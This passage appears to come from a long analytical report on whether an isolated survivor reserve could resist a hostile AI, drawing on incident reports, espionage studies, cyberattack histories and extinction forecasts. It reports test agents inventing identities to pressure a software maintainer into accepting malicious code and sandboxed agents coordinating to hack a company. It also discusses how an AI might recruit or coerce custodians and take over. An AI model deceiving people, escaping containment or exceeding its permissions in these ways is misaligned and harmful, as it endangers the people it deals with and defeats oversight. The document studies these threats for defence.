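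### A maintainer who refused

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the government, partly by having them try to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which seven models attempted this in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

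In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to wrongly conclude that it couldn't finish the task within the rules. But in others it had the instructions it needed and still broke the rules.

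Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the other two. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were affected, or about one in five, compared with one in 35 for Sol. AISI cannot say how often this would happen outside such permissive tests, or how far the agent believed that the people it approached were real.

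The maintainer was in much the same position as a custodian of the mine, deciding alone what to let in while one agent posing as several people urged him or her to say yes. An AI couldn't use this tactic on residents who had lived together for six years, but it could use it on the minister in the capital, who would have trouble telling whether forty letters came from forty worried citizens or from one AI.

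The refusal is encouraging because an alert person with ordinary habits of checking was enough to stop the agent. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent that one software project turns away can try thousands of others, whereas the mine has only a few custodians for it to try.

The agents had been active for three days when AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and shut down every run within an hour. People can respond this way as long as they still control the computers an AI depends on.

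### Isolation that existed only on paper

OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 after coordinating on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board, each in a separate sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it.

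A government should therefore test the mine's isolation before relying on it. The plans may show no outside connection even though a contractor has left a modem on the ventilation system so that he can check it from home. Someone other than the builders should spend a few weeks trying to get messages in and out, and repeat the test after every repair.

### Who actually pays for the errands

The agents in the AISI test tried to get help by deceiving people. Paying people is simpler. Since February 2026, agents have been able to use a website called RentAHuman to search for workers, advertise jobs and pay whoever does them. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* claims more than 787,000 profiles, but Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out that a count of profiles doesn't show how many of those people have earned anything.

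Humans posted some of the best-known jobs on RentAHuman. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an artist trying out the site paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". Someone else earned €9 for walking in circles in front of Porto's city hall, and the listing gave no reason. RentAHuman's founder told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings.

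*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from one day in May, nearly all of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labeled as coming from humans and 72 as coming from agents or bots. Those 72 came from only 20 account names. Nearly half of the 779 listings called for some physical action, and more than half had already been cancelled.

Some listings labelled "human" may have come from AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings from the site's first weeks and found that about a third had arrived through software channels instead of the ordinary web page. A person can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that an AI was acting alone. Nearly every listing was labelled "human", including those posted by software, and workers had no reliable way to tell who the client was.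 Someone hired by an AI might therefore not know that an AI is involved.

Few of these listings seem to have led to paid work. Mehta and Deshkumar found that clients had filled almost none of the places they advertised. One of the two researchers did a small job as a test, and nobody accepted the work or paid for it. A reporter earned nothing in two days on the site, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* relays interviews with four registered workers, none of whom had received a job from an AI. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, calls for similar measurements on other sites and at later dates before anyone generalises about how common this is.

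The listings do suggest that workers would be easy to find. One that Mehta and Deshkumar classed as account fraud drew 87 applications. Another, from an account calling itself "Claude", offered $10 for photographs of a glacier tagged with their exact location. An AI looking for the mine would also want photographs of remote places, and a hiker who took them would have no reason to be suspicious.

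### Agents that have hired staff

Hiring by AI agents is better documented in cases where a company gave the agent money and legal backing. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how the San Francisco startup Andon Labs leased a shop, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers. Another Andon agent advertised for a café barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. On a smaller scale, an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*.

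These transactions were real, but they had human support. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the company also helped with the lease and permits. Andon Labs also gains publicity from the shop, which blooloop's *Andon Market* describes as a live experiment as well as a retail outlet. An AI acting against everyone's wishes would have to find its own money and a person or company willing to sign contracts for it.

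Luna was better at hiring people than at managing them. It didn't tell applicants at the start that their only boss would be an AI, and it forgot to schedule anyone for the shop's opening day. When one employee proved unsatisfactory, it spent months issuing warnings and arranging training. It recommended dismissal only after it was reminded of its own rules, and humans at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. When Fortune's journalists tested another Andon agent with dozens of simultaneous orders, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it hadn't made. The company's co-founder told Lichtenberg that his agents do well with a single task but get "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once.

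To send an expedition to a remote mine, an agent would have to manage drivers, equipment and fuel all at once, and deal with people who change their minds. Today's agents could probably pay someone to photograph a hillside, but none of these cases comes close to showing that an agent could organise forty people to force their way into a guarded tunnel.

In an early test by ARC Evals (now METR), a language model tried to hire someone through the gig-work site TaskRabbit, with a researcher typing and clicking for it. Agents can now type and click for themselves, but the firms that sell AI assistants still hire many people. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, relaying a CNBC report, describes three such firms that pay people to make phone calls and do other jobs their software can't do reliably. One of them, Duckbill, lets other developers connect their own software to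 its network of workers. A hostile AI could be a customer of such a firm without dealing with a worker directly.

### What robots can do outside a factory

An AI that couldn't rely on people would need machines. The world's factories contain millions of industrial robots, but most stand in one place and repeat a few movements on parts that arrive in a known position. They would be useful for building an AI's equipment, but not for working at the entrance to a mine.

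Robots that move around or handle varied objects are improving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison between robots trained for one task each and a model first trained on many. Across 1,800 trials with real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the general model did as well or better on nearly every task, though it still needed extra training for them. Epoch considers robots too unreliable at harder manipulation tasks for wide commercial use. Robots already do simpler jobs commercially, such as warehouse picking, delivery and underwater navigation. Epoch wrote this when Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were current models, so robots may be more capable now.

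A more recent test used about the cheapest walking robots available. In October 2026, a startup called Dimensional offered people $20 an hour to walk robot dogs around San Francisco, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*. The company compared how the dogs performed when controlled by humans and by AI agents, and the agents still struggled. The walkers also had to carry the 15-kilogram dogs back to the office if they overheated or stopped working.

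Both Cotra and Lee could cite this test in their dispute. The AI did worse than people with the same machine, which fits Cotra's view that robots mainly lack intelligence. The breakdowns fit Lee's view that the hardware holds robots back, because a more skilled operator doesn't stop a motor from overheating. Price no longer seems to be much of an obstacle. The dogs cost about $2,000 each, and Dimensional has already bought more than a hundred robot dogs and 50 humanoids.

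Humanoid robots also fall down if they lose power, so an expert interviewed by Scientific American prefers arms and a head on a wheeled base. The same expert was surprised by how well robots now judge force by watching things bend, for example when spreading peanut butter on bread. This is progress in handling soft objects, but the robots were working indoors, with power nearby and people to fix problems.

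Military drones are the machines best suited to reaching a remote site. Ukrainian drones have struck Russian refineries more than a thousand kilometres away, and a drone can fly to stored coordinates without a pilot. Ground crews still assemble, fuel and launch the drones, and somebody has to choose the target.

### Four jobs in an attack on a remote site

To capture the mine, an AI would have to find it, reach it, break in and hold it. Machines are much closer to finding and reaching it without human help than to breaking in and holding it.

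| Job | What machines can do now | Where people are still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Search records and photograph the ground from above | Talking to informants, checking a doubtful site on foot |
| Reaching | Fly long distances to known coordinates | Launch, refuelling, repair, moving heavy equipment over rough ground |
| Breaching | Damage what stands on the surface, or dig with operators and a supply line | Clearing rubble, fixing stuck machines, dealing with surprises underground |
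| Holding | Watch an entrance with cameras and drones | Repairs and fresh supplies for months or years |

Breaching the reserve looks like the hardest task for present machines, because it combines heavy work with unmapped conditions. The residents could also make it harder during the attempt, for instance by blocking a passage behind them. Commercial robots work without opposition, so even their best success rates would be too optimistic for a defended tunnel.

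But an AI may not need to do all four. If it only wants to stop the residents from rebuilding, it can keep them inside, which requires no work underground. This is easier if the reserve has one entrance than if it has several exits a few kilometres apart. The AI would still have to keep its machines running outside, perhaps for decades, and today that requires people and spare parts.

### Where present systems stand

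None of the agents in these cases had escaped for good, so none strictly belongs on the scale of out-of-control AIs. If one did escape with its present abilities, it would be a dependent AI, because it would have to deceive or hire someone to do almost any physical job. It would be more dangerous to a government minister than to a physical site such as a mine.

A more capable AI could become partly independent by taking control of existing machines, such as delivery robots, warehouse fleets and drones. How independent it became would depend on how many of them work without attendants, and the robot dogs suggest that an AI could own a machine and still be far from able to rely on it. Nothing observed so far is close to self-sufficiency, which would require, among other things, robots that can repair other robots.

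These observations go out of date quickly, though. They describe models that companies had released or were testing in 2026. Agents that now forget to staff a shop are improving much faster than anyone can dig and stock a mine.

### Machines built for a different purpose

Commercial robots also have to meet standards that an attacker could ignore. A delivery company needs its robots to arrive nearly every time and never to hurt anyone. Suppose instead that a robot has a one-in-five chance of reaching the mine's entrance. No courier firm would buy it. But if an AI sent ten, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one arrived would be

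1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

Common-cause failure helps the residents here, because the same snowdrift might stop all ten machines. But an AI with enough machines could send them in different seasons or by different routes. Knowing that a robot is too unreliable for commercial use is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

A superintelligence also wouldn't be limited to the robots that companies sell. Much of robotics goes into machines that can share a kitchen or a warehouse with people, but a digging machine doesn't need legs or a gentle grip. If the main problem is control, a superintelligence might solve it with new software for existing hardware, perhaps within weeks. Improving motors and batteries would take longer, because it would have to build and test new ones.

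Today's limits are therefore most useful for predicting the period just after control is lost. The AI's first new machines would have to come from existing factories and the people who work in them, and a robot that fails on a San Francisco street this year would probably fail on a mountain road next month. These limits are of very little use for predicting what might arrive at the mine after the AI had run its own factories for ten years. By then, the residents would have to rely on physical limits that apply to any machine and on the AI having a better use for its equipment.

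## Case histories of isolated sites and offline backups

Nobody has tested a reserve against a hostile AI, but people have tried to isolate a nuclear plant, a company's records and an island from lesser threats. In these cases, isolation worked best against threats that could not plan.

### An air gap with visitors

Iran kept the control systems of its underground uranium enrichment plant at Natanz off outside networks, but the Stuxnet malware still infected them. Many security experts suspect the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged any part in the attack. After a two-year investigation, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant concluded that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence in 2005 had brought the malware in by installing infected equipment during a visit in 2007 (Aksunger, 2024, *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*). The newspaper spoke to dozens of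 people, including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services, according to NL Times.

The account of who the recruit was has already changed once. Two journalists writing in 2019 believed he was an Iranian mechanic, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* discusses the later Dutch dispute over how much the country's own services knew. According to the security news site OODA Loop, it is unclear how much the engineer knew about what he was carrying. If he knew nothing, a guard could not have uncovered the sabotage by questioning him about his loyalties.

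The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says that one version of the attack was apparently active by late 2007, when Iran was still setting up the plant's first group of about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The mine would probably be most exposed at the same stage, while electricians and delivery drivers come and go every day. Sealing the mine later would not remove anything they had left inside.

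Most of the known damage came later. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than ordinary breakdowns would explain. They treated Stuxnet as a possible cause then, but were more confident by February 2011. Dawn quotes them as saying that the attack delayed the plant's expansion and that the Iranians probably didn't know why their machines were breaking. But according to Iran Times's report on the same analysis, the attack did not stop or even delay the build-up of enriched uranium.

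The attackers had at least four years, someone who could get inside, and malware that reportedly cost a billion dollars. They broke about one machine in nine, and the plant kept doing its main job. Defenders of reserves can fairly cite this as an expensive breach that caused only a limited delay. But the attackers may have held back to avoid discovery, and an AI that only wanted to wreck the mine would have less reason to hold back.

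The loss also looks worse compared with Iran's supply of spare parts. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. With 9,000 installed, it had materials for 3,000 to 6,000 more, and replacing 1,000 broken ones used up between a sixth and a third of that reserve. A similar loss would be worse for a mine that can't buy bearings, because Iran could at least try to import more materials. Albright told CBS News that the breach also damaged the Iranians' confidence in their most sensitive site. Residents who stopped trusting their machines might switch off working equipment.

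### How long spies last

The attackers at Natanz needed only one insider. Bunn and Sagan, in their guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. These thefts are a good reason to worry about insiders, but a government can't tell from them how likely any particular insider is to become disloyal.

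*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) contains the longest count of betrayals. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences, grouped by when they began. The study comes from a research centre that the US Defense Department set up after a navy radioman had sold secrets for about twenty years.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
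|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: a grievance, usually about work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Stopped before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Across the three groups, 155 people managed to pass information. About three-quarters of them spied for at least a year, and 36 percent for at least five. Some were discovered only long after they had stopped, so the time to detection was longer still. In the custody models, the ten-year risk rose steeply if recruited keyholders stayed recruited, and these spies' careers suggest that some would.

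Herbig finds the decline in long spying careers heartening, but part of the decline may not be real. Someone who began spying in 2012 could not have reached five years by the end of the count, and anyone still undetected would not appear in it.

Money also mattered less than people tend to assume. In the latest group, 68 percent of those whose payments are known received nothing. Many of the unpaid spies in the study were stopped before they could be paid, but about a quarter were acting for a country or cause and didn't ask for money. An AI might therefore do as well by giving a custodian a cause as by offering her a bribe. Friends or relatives brought in 11 of the 27 people in the latest group who had a recruiter.

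James Fondren, a retired air force officer, was one of the recruits. In the late 1990s an acquaintance from his country club offered to pay him for opinion papers on Asia, supposedly for an academic friend in Hong Kong who in fact worked for the Chinese government. Fondren's new consulting business had no other clients, and by 2008 he had written 30 papers for $800 to $1,500 each. He had meanwhile returned to work for the U.S. government with a top-secret clearance, and prosecutors said the papers were thinly disguised classified reports. An AI without a body could pose as the academic friend.

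More than half of the spies Herbig studied were volunteers, who typically began by contacting an embassy or a foreign agent. The mine should therefore limit outgoing messages as well as incoming ones, because a resident who wants to defect could contact the AI first.

The study doesn't give a rate of betrayal, because it doesn't compare the spies with people who stayed loyal. Its 209 cases average about three a year. If two million people had access to secrets in a typical year (an invented figure), that would be 1.5 known spies per million people per year. Even if the authorities caught only one spy in a hundred, the true rate would be 0.015 percent a year, several hundred times lower than the 10 percent in the custody models.

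But most of those two million people probably never received an offer. An AI could repeatedly approach every custodian it could reach and adjust its offer after each refusal. The low rate is better evidence of how many residents would betray the mine unprompted, which is probably very few.

Coercion is rare in the American record, but it can defeat a rule that two people must act together. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery in Northern Ireland at a bank whose vault opened only if two managers cooperated. They write that the thieves kidnapped both managers' families and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The mine could reduce this danger by letting custodians bring their families inside, but the minister, whose children go to school in the capital, could still be coerced.

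The dice experiments suggested that partners can corrupt each other. Real conspiracies are not especially rare, making up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In 1998, a group at a Russian nuclear weapons site tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold such material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

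People who turn on their employers often give some warning. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 97 percent had already worried a supervisor or colleague, and 92 percent of the cases followed a setback at work such as a demotion or a dispute. The two hundred residents would be well placed to notice that a neighbour was disgruntled, but would find it harder to do anything about him. Large organisations often transfer a difficult colleague, but the mine could not send anyone away without releasing a person who knows where it is.

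### Power restored by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders in the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies cut power to about 225,000 customers, and at one company they cut off 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). In some areas the outage lasted six hours. The intruders also jammed the companies' phone lines with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* (2015).

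The Ukrainian grid was not isolated. According to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, the attackers had spent about six months inside the network undetected. But they could not remotely stop crews from running the equipment by hand. The operators switched to manual control and restored power within hours, although they had to work under constraints for a long time afterwards.

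Six months of preparation produced at most six hours of darkness, or roughly 700 hours of preparation for each hour of outage. RAND's researchers hope physical safeguards will force an AI to put in similarly large effort for little disruption. The case also supports sheltering engineers who can run a grid without computers, provided they keep in practice.

The crews had several advantages that people coming out of the mine might lack. Their lines and transformers were still usable, they could drive to the substations on ordinary roads, and nobody tried to stop them when they arrived. An AI that depends on people might be unable to stop the people from the mine, and might even have reason to let them restore power, but a self-sufficient AI could have machines waiting at the substations to stop them.

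### The copy that missed the attack

NotPetya, malware aimed at firms that did business in Ukraine, struck the shipping company Maersk in June 2017. It crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Maersk's ships kept sailing, but its booking systems and port gates stopped working.

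Maersk had recent backups of almost all its servers but none of its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that recorded who was allowed to use which systems. *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018), which quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, explains that these machines constantly copied data from one another, so in theory any one could stand in for the rest. This was good protection against a fire in one office, but not against malware that could reach all of them.

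A single copy survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Greenberg places it in Ghana, where the connection was too slow to send the data. None of the local staff had a British visa, so one flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) reprints that passage. But Maersk's former security chief, Adam Banks, told a 2025 conference that the server was in Lagos and that the company jet collected the drive, as Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports. The handover in Nigeria may explain the confusion. BTW Media's *The Day Global Shipping Lost Its Digital Memory* notes that the Ghana version comes from journalism, not an official forensic report.

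The accounts also differ on cost and recovery time. Maersk reported a loss of $250–300 million, whereas Banks puts it at $700 million. The company's chair described reinstalling 45,000 computers in ten days, but Banks says the business took three months to get fully back online. He thinks the surviving copy saved up to four weeks.

The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* warns that luck is no basis for a company's survival, which is true, but this luck may not have been so extraordinary. Suppose that each of the 150 machines lost power for 48 hours once a year, at random. Each would be offline about 0.55 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one was offline at any given moment would be

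1 − (1 − 0.0055)^150 ≈ 0.56

Most of Maersk's offices presumably had steadier power than that, so the real chance was lower. Still, a company with many sites can get some protection if a few of them are offline at any time. It could also do this deliberately by disconnecting one copy each week in turn.

Rotating offline backups works against malware that does its damage within an hour and can't delay its attack. An AI that knew about the rotation could hide in each copy as it was reconnected, and attack only once it was in all of them. A copy that stays offline for years is safer from this, but its contents go out of date.

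Maersk also had trouble using its backups because the index that listed them was on an infected server. The office phones ran over the same network, so Banks had his assistant write down numbers on a sheet of paper. A printed list of what is stored where could be as useful to the mine as another shelf of spare parts.

Most of the recovery depended on outside companies that were still operating. Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 extra people, Microsoft helped, and firms that had escaped the attack lent engineers. The hard drive let all these people start sooner, but the mine's residents could not count on such help.

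### Two Samoas

In November 1918 the steamer Talune carried influenza from Auckland to Western Samoa, which was then under New Zealand's military administration. Officials let the passengers ashore, and about 8,500 people died, more than a fifth of the population.

American Samoa lies less than a hundred kilometres to the east. Its governor, the naval officer John Poyer, learned of the epidemic from radio news and quarantined arriving ships. Islanders patrolled the shore to turn back boats from the west. American Samoa recorded no influenza deaths in that pandemic.

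This is the clearest success of the four, because the neighbouring islands show what would probably have happened without the quarantine. The two populations shared a language and way of life, and many families had relatives in both. It is also the most like a reserve, since the governor was protecting people rather than data or machines.

The islanders could grow and catch much of their own food, so they could turn ships away without going hungry. Their situation was closer to Robin Hanson's plan for a refuge of farmers and hunters than to a mine full of lathes. They also only had to hold out for a limited time, because the worst of the epidemic passed through nearby islands within weeks. In the delay model's terms, the danger ended at a high rate, *r*, so a modest barrier was enough.

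Poyer's isolation was almost the reverse of what a reserve would need against an AI. He kept people out but let messages in, and the messages saved lives because influenza can't falsify the news. A superintelligence might have sent him a convincing report that the epidemic was over, or persuaded a patrolman that his sister was dying on the other shore and needed to be brought across.

### What makes an attacker stop

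These threats differ in whether they can approach people, whether they can learn from failure, and what eventually ends the danger.

| Threat | Offers or threats to people | Change of plan after a failure | What ends the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918 | None | None, apart from mutation | It runs out of people to infect |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None | None once released | It runs out of machines it can reach |
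| Intruders in Ukraine, 2015 | Possible | Yes | Budgets, orders, fear of retaliation |
| The attackers at Natanz | Reportedly recruited a visitor | Yes | Budgets, politics, fear of exposure |
| A superintelligence | Yes, through any open channel | Yes, and fast | Defeat, or a better use for its resources |

Isolation saved the most where the threat could only spread. A virus can't negotiate, or notice that it has missed an island and try to reach it. NotPetya couldn't either, and its makers had other targets and probably never knew that Maersk's last copy existed. The air gap failed at Natanz, where the attackers wanted to reach that particular plant and could recruit people to help. A few cases can't prove a rule, but this pattern is what we would expect if the critics are right.

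Human attackers, though, have deadlines and need someone to approve their budgets. Stuxnet's makers had to hide their work from Iran, and perhaps from some of their own allies, and a new government might have cancelled the operation. If a mine outlasted one hostile government, the next might have no interest in attacking it.

An AI that still depends on people would face some of the same limits as the attackers of Natanz. It would have to find money, trust its accomplices and avoid being noticed. It could therefore probably do to an isolated site roughly what they did, which was to get in after a few years, at great expense, and do partial damage. A self-sufficient AI would be more dangerous than this comparison suggests, because people could not cut its funding.

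### The cases nobody hears about

Case histories leave out breaches that nobody detected. Herbig says there are undoubtedly more American spies whom the authorities have not made public, and still more whom they have not uncovered. Taylor and Snow, in an earlier study of American traitors, had to leave out anyone who was never caught. The breach at Natanz is well known partly because the malware became public. If it hadn't, Iran's engineers might have gone on blaming poor workmanship, and the plant might now be cited as an example of a successful air gap.

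Successes also go unrecorded. A site that nobody attacks produces no news, and neither does one that turns away an attacker without noticing him. Bunn and Sagan mention an inspector who found a guard at an American nuclear facility asleep for more than half an hour. Nobody treated it as serious, because no terrorists were attacking at the time. Someone counting only break-ins would have counted that night as a success for the guards.

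To see how far this can distort the figures, suppose there are 100 isolated sites. Attackers try to get into ten and succeed at five, and the public hears about two of those five. Dividing the known breaches by all the sites gives a failure rate of 2 percent. Counting only the sites in the news gives 100 percent. The rate that matters to a site facing a determined attacker is 50 percent, and outsiders could not work it out from the public record. This problem affects American Samoa less than the other cases, because an outbreak that killed a fifth of the population would have been hard to miss.

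A government could test its reserve by staging attacks on it, but people can compromise such tests. Until 2003, the guard force at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium, scored "outstanding" in its security exercises, and its contractor collected $2.2 million in bonuses. Investigators later found that managers had told the guards up to three weeks beforehand which buildings the mock attackers would target. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and were hammering on the wall of the uranium store before anyone checked the alarms.

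## Scenario studies and forecasts of attacks on isolated survivors

There is no recorded case of an attacker trying to kill everyone on Earth, so researchers have worked through hypothetical attacks and forecasters have estimated their probabilities. Most of this work is about whether anyone would survive, which is much easier to achieve than preserving a reserve that can rebuild industry.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

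In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

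RAND's 2025 report "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit everyone or to irradiate all the farmland, and people live too far apart. These limits protect the species but not a particular site, because one warhead might be enough to bury the entrance of a mine whose location the AI knew.

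Pandemics worried them more. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the arithmetic is right:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

This assumes that everyone catches the disease, so anyone who avoided it would add to the number of survivors. A disease that infected everyone would have to kill about 99.99994 percent of people to leave fewer than 5,000 alive.

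The 820,000 survivors would be thinly spread, at one person in 10,000, so a town of 50,000 would have about five. If the disease got into the mine, there would be about a 2 percent chance that any of the two hundred residents survived. Keeping it out would leave two hundred people, as many as would survive in a city of two million, already living together with their tools.

RAND could not rule out extinction by disease. Vermeer thinks the main obstacle for an AI would be the communities that isolated themselves once they heard of the outbreak, because the AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way. The mine would have an advantage over these communities because it would already be sealed when the news came.

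The third scenario was deliberate overheating of the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. According to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND considered this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the hypothesis, though it was unclear what an AI would contribute. A mine would be little help, because the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years and the residents have only several years of fuel.

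In all three scenarios, the AI would need to aim for extinction, control the relevant physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to keep running without human maintainers. The last ability is close to what Cotra calls self-sufficiency. An AI that still needed electricians and killed most of them would probably lose power before it could hunt down the people in the mine, so RAND's follow-up attack is mainly a danger from a self-sufficient AI.

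The RAND report also qualifies its reassurance. According to The Sociable, it accepts that a capable attacker might combine methods, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The mine's store of seed and medicine would be useful in that second disaster even if no AI ever searched for it.

### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on extinction risks, replied that RAND had set the AI an unnecessarily hard task, because an AI does not have to kill eight billion people to take control of them. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once in control, the Observatory argued, an AI could bring about extinction by any means and over any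 length of time. The Observatory also asked why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of.

In the comments, one critic objected that the reply had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied extinction and not loss of control. The critic argued, for example, that control of governments doesn't create more warheads. The critic also thought that anyone who rejects RAND's three methods should describe at least one other, but agreed with the Observatory that RAND had probably underestimated what drones can already do. A defender of the reply answered that loss of control makes extinction easier, since an AI in control could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext.

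The Observatory is right that control probably comes before extinction, and RAND's requirement that the AI hide its work matters much less after a takeover. But Rotterdam is a weaker example than it looks, because the Dutch surrendered when the German army had overrun much of the country, and most of them expected to live under occupation. People who knew that surrender meant death would have less reason to stop fighting.

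An AI trying to kill everyone would also find it harder to use human helpers towards the end. People who carried out past genocides expected to survive them, but this AI would eventually have to kill its own helpers, who would be armed and might work out what was coming. This difficulty protects the mine much less than it protects the species, because the AI needs only a few hundred soldiers to destroy the mine and can promise to let them live.

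The claim about unlimited time can be put more exactly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the period after an AI takeover with an extinction hazard *m*, which may change from year to year. The chance that humanity is still alive after *t* years is

*M*(*t*) = *e*^(−∫*m*(*s*) d*s*)

where the integral adds up the hazard from the takeover to year *t*. Suppose the hazard stays at 0.001 a year. Humanity then has a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 0.005 percent chance of lasting ten thousand, so the Observatory's point holds. But if the hazard starts at 0.001 and halves every century, it never adds up to more than about 0.14, and the chance of surviving forever is about 87 percent.

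Extinction is therefore certain over unlimited time only if the danger doesn't fade fast enough. It might fade for a fishing village, because the AI would have little reason to attack a village that had been harmless for three centuries. But the danger to a reserve might rise each time the residents got another machine working.

### A tournament with a threshold of 5,000 survivors

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They discussed their forecasts in teams and competed for prizes. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, and it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute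 and Rose Hadshar give these median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

| Cause and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because it divides one median by another. Still, both groups seem to have thought that most AI catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 people alive. The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to kill nearly everyone. The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because an AI can deliberately hunt down survivors.

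Two teams gave reasons to expect survivors. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in tribes that avoid all contact with the outside world, so a disease or a war would have to reach almost all of them to meet the threshold. The other team expected an AI to treat only some of humanity as rivals. It compared remote villagers to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose little or no threat to it.

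The residents of the mine would be among the rivals, so this argument doesn't apply to them. The threshold of 5,000 people also suits a reserve poorly. If only the mine's two hundred residents survived, with their machine shop intact, the outcome would still count as human extinction in the tournament. Losing the mine would not count as extinction if the people of the Sahara were unharmed.

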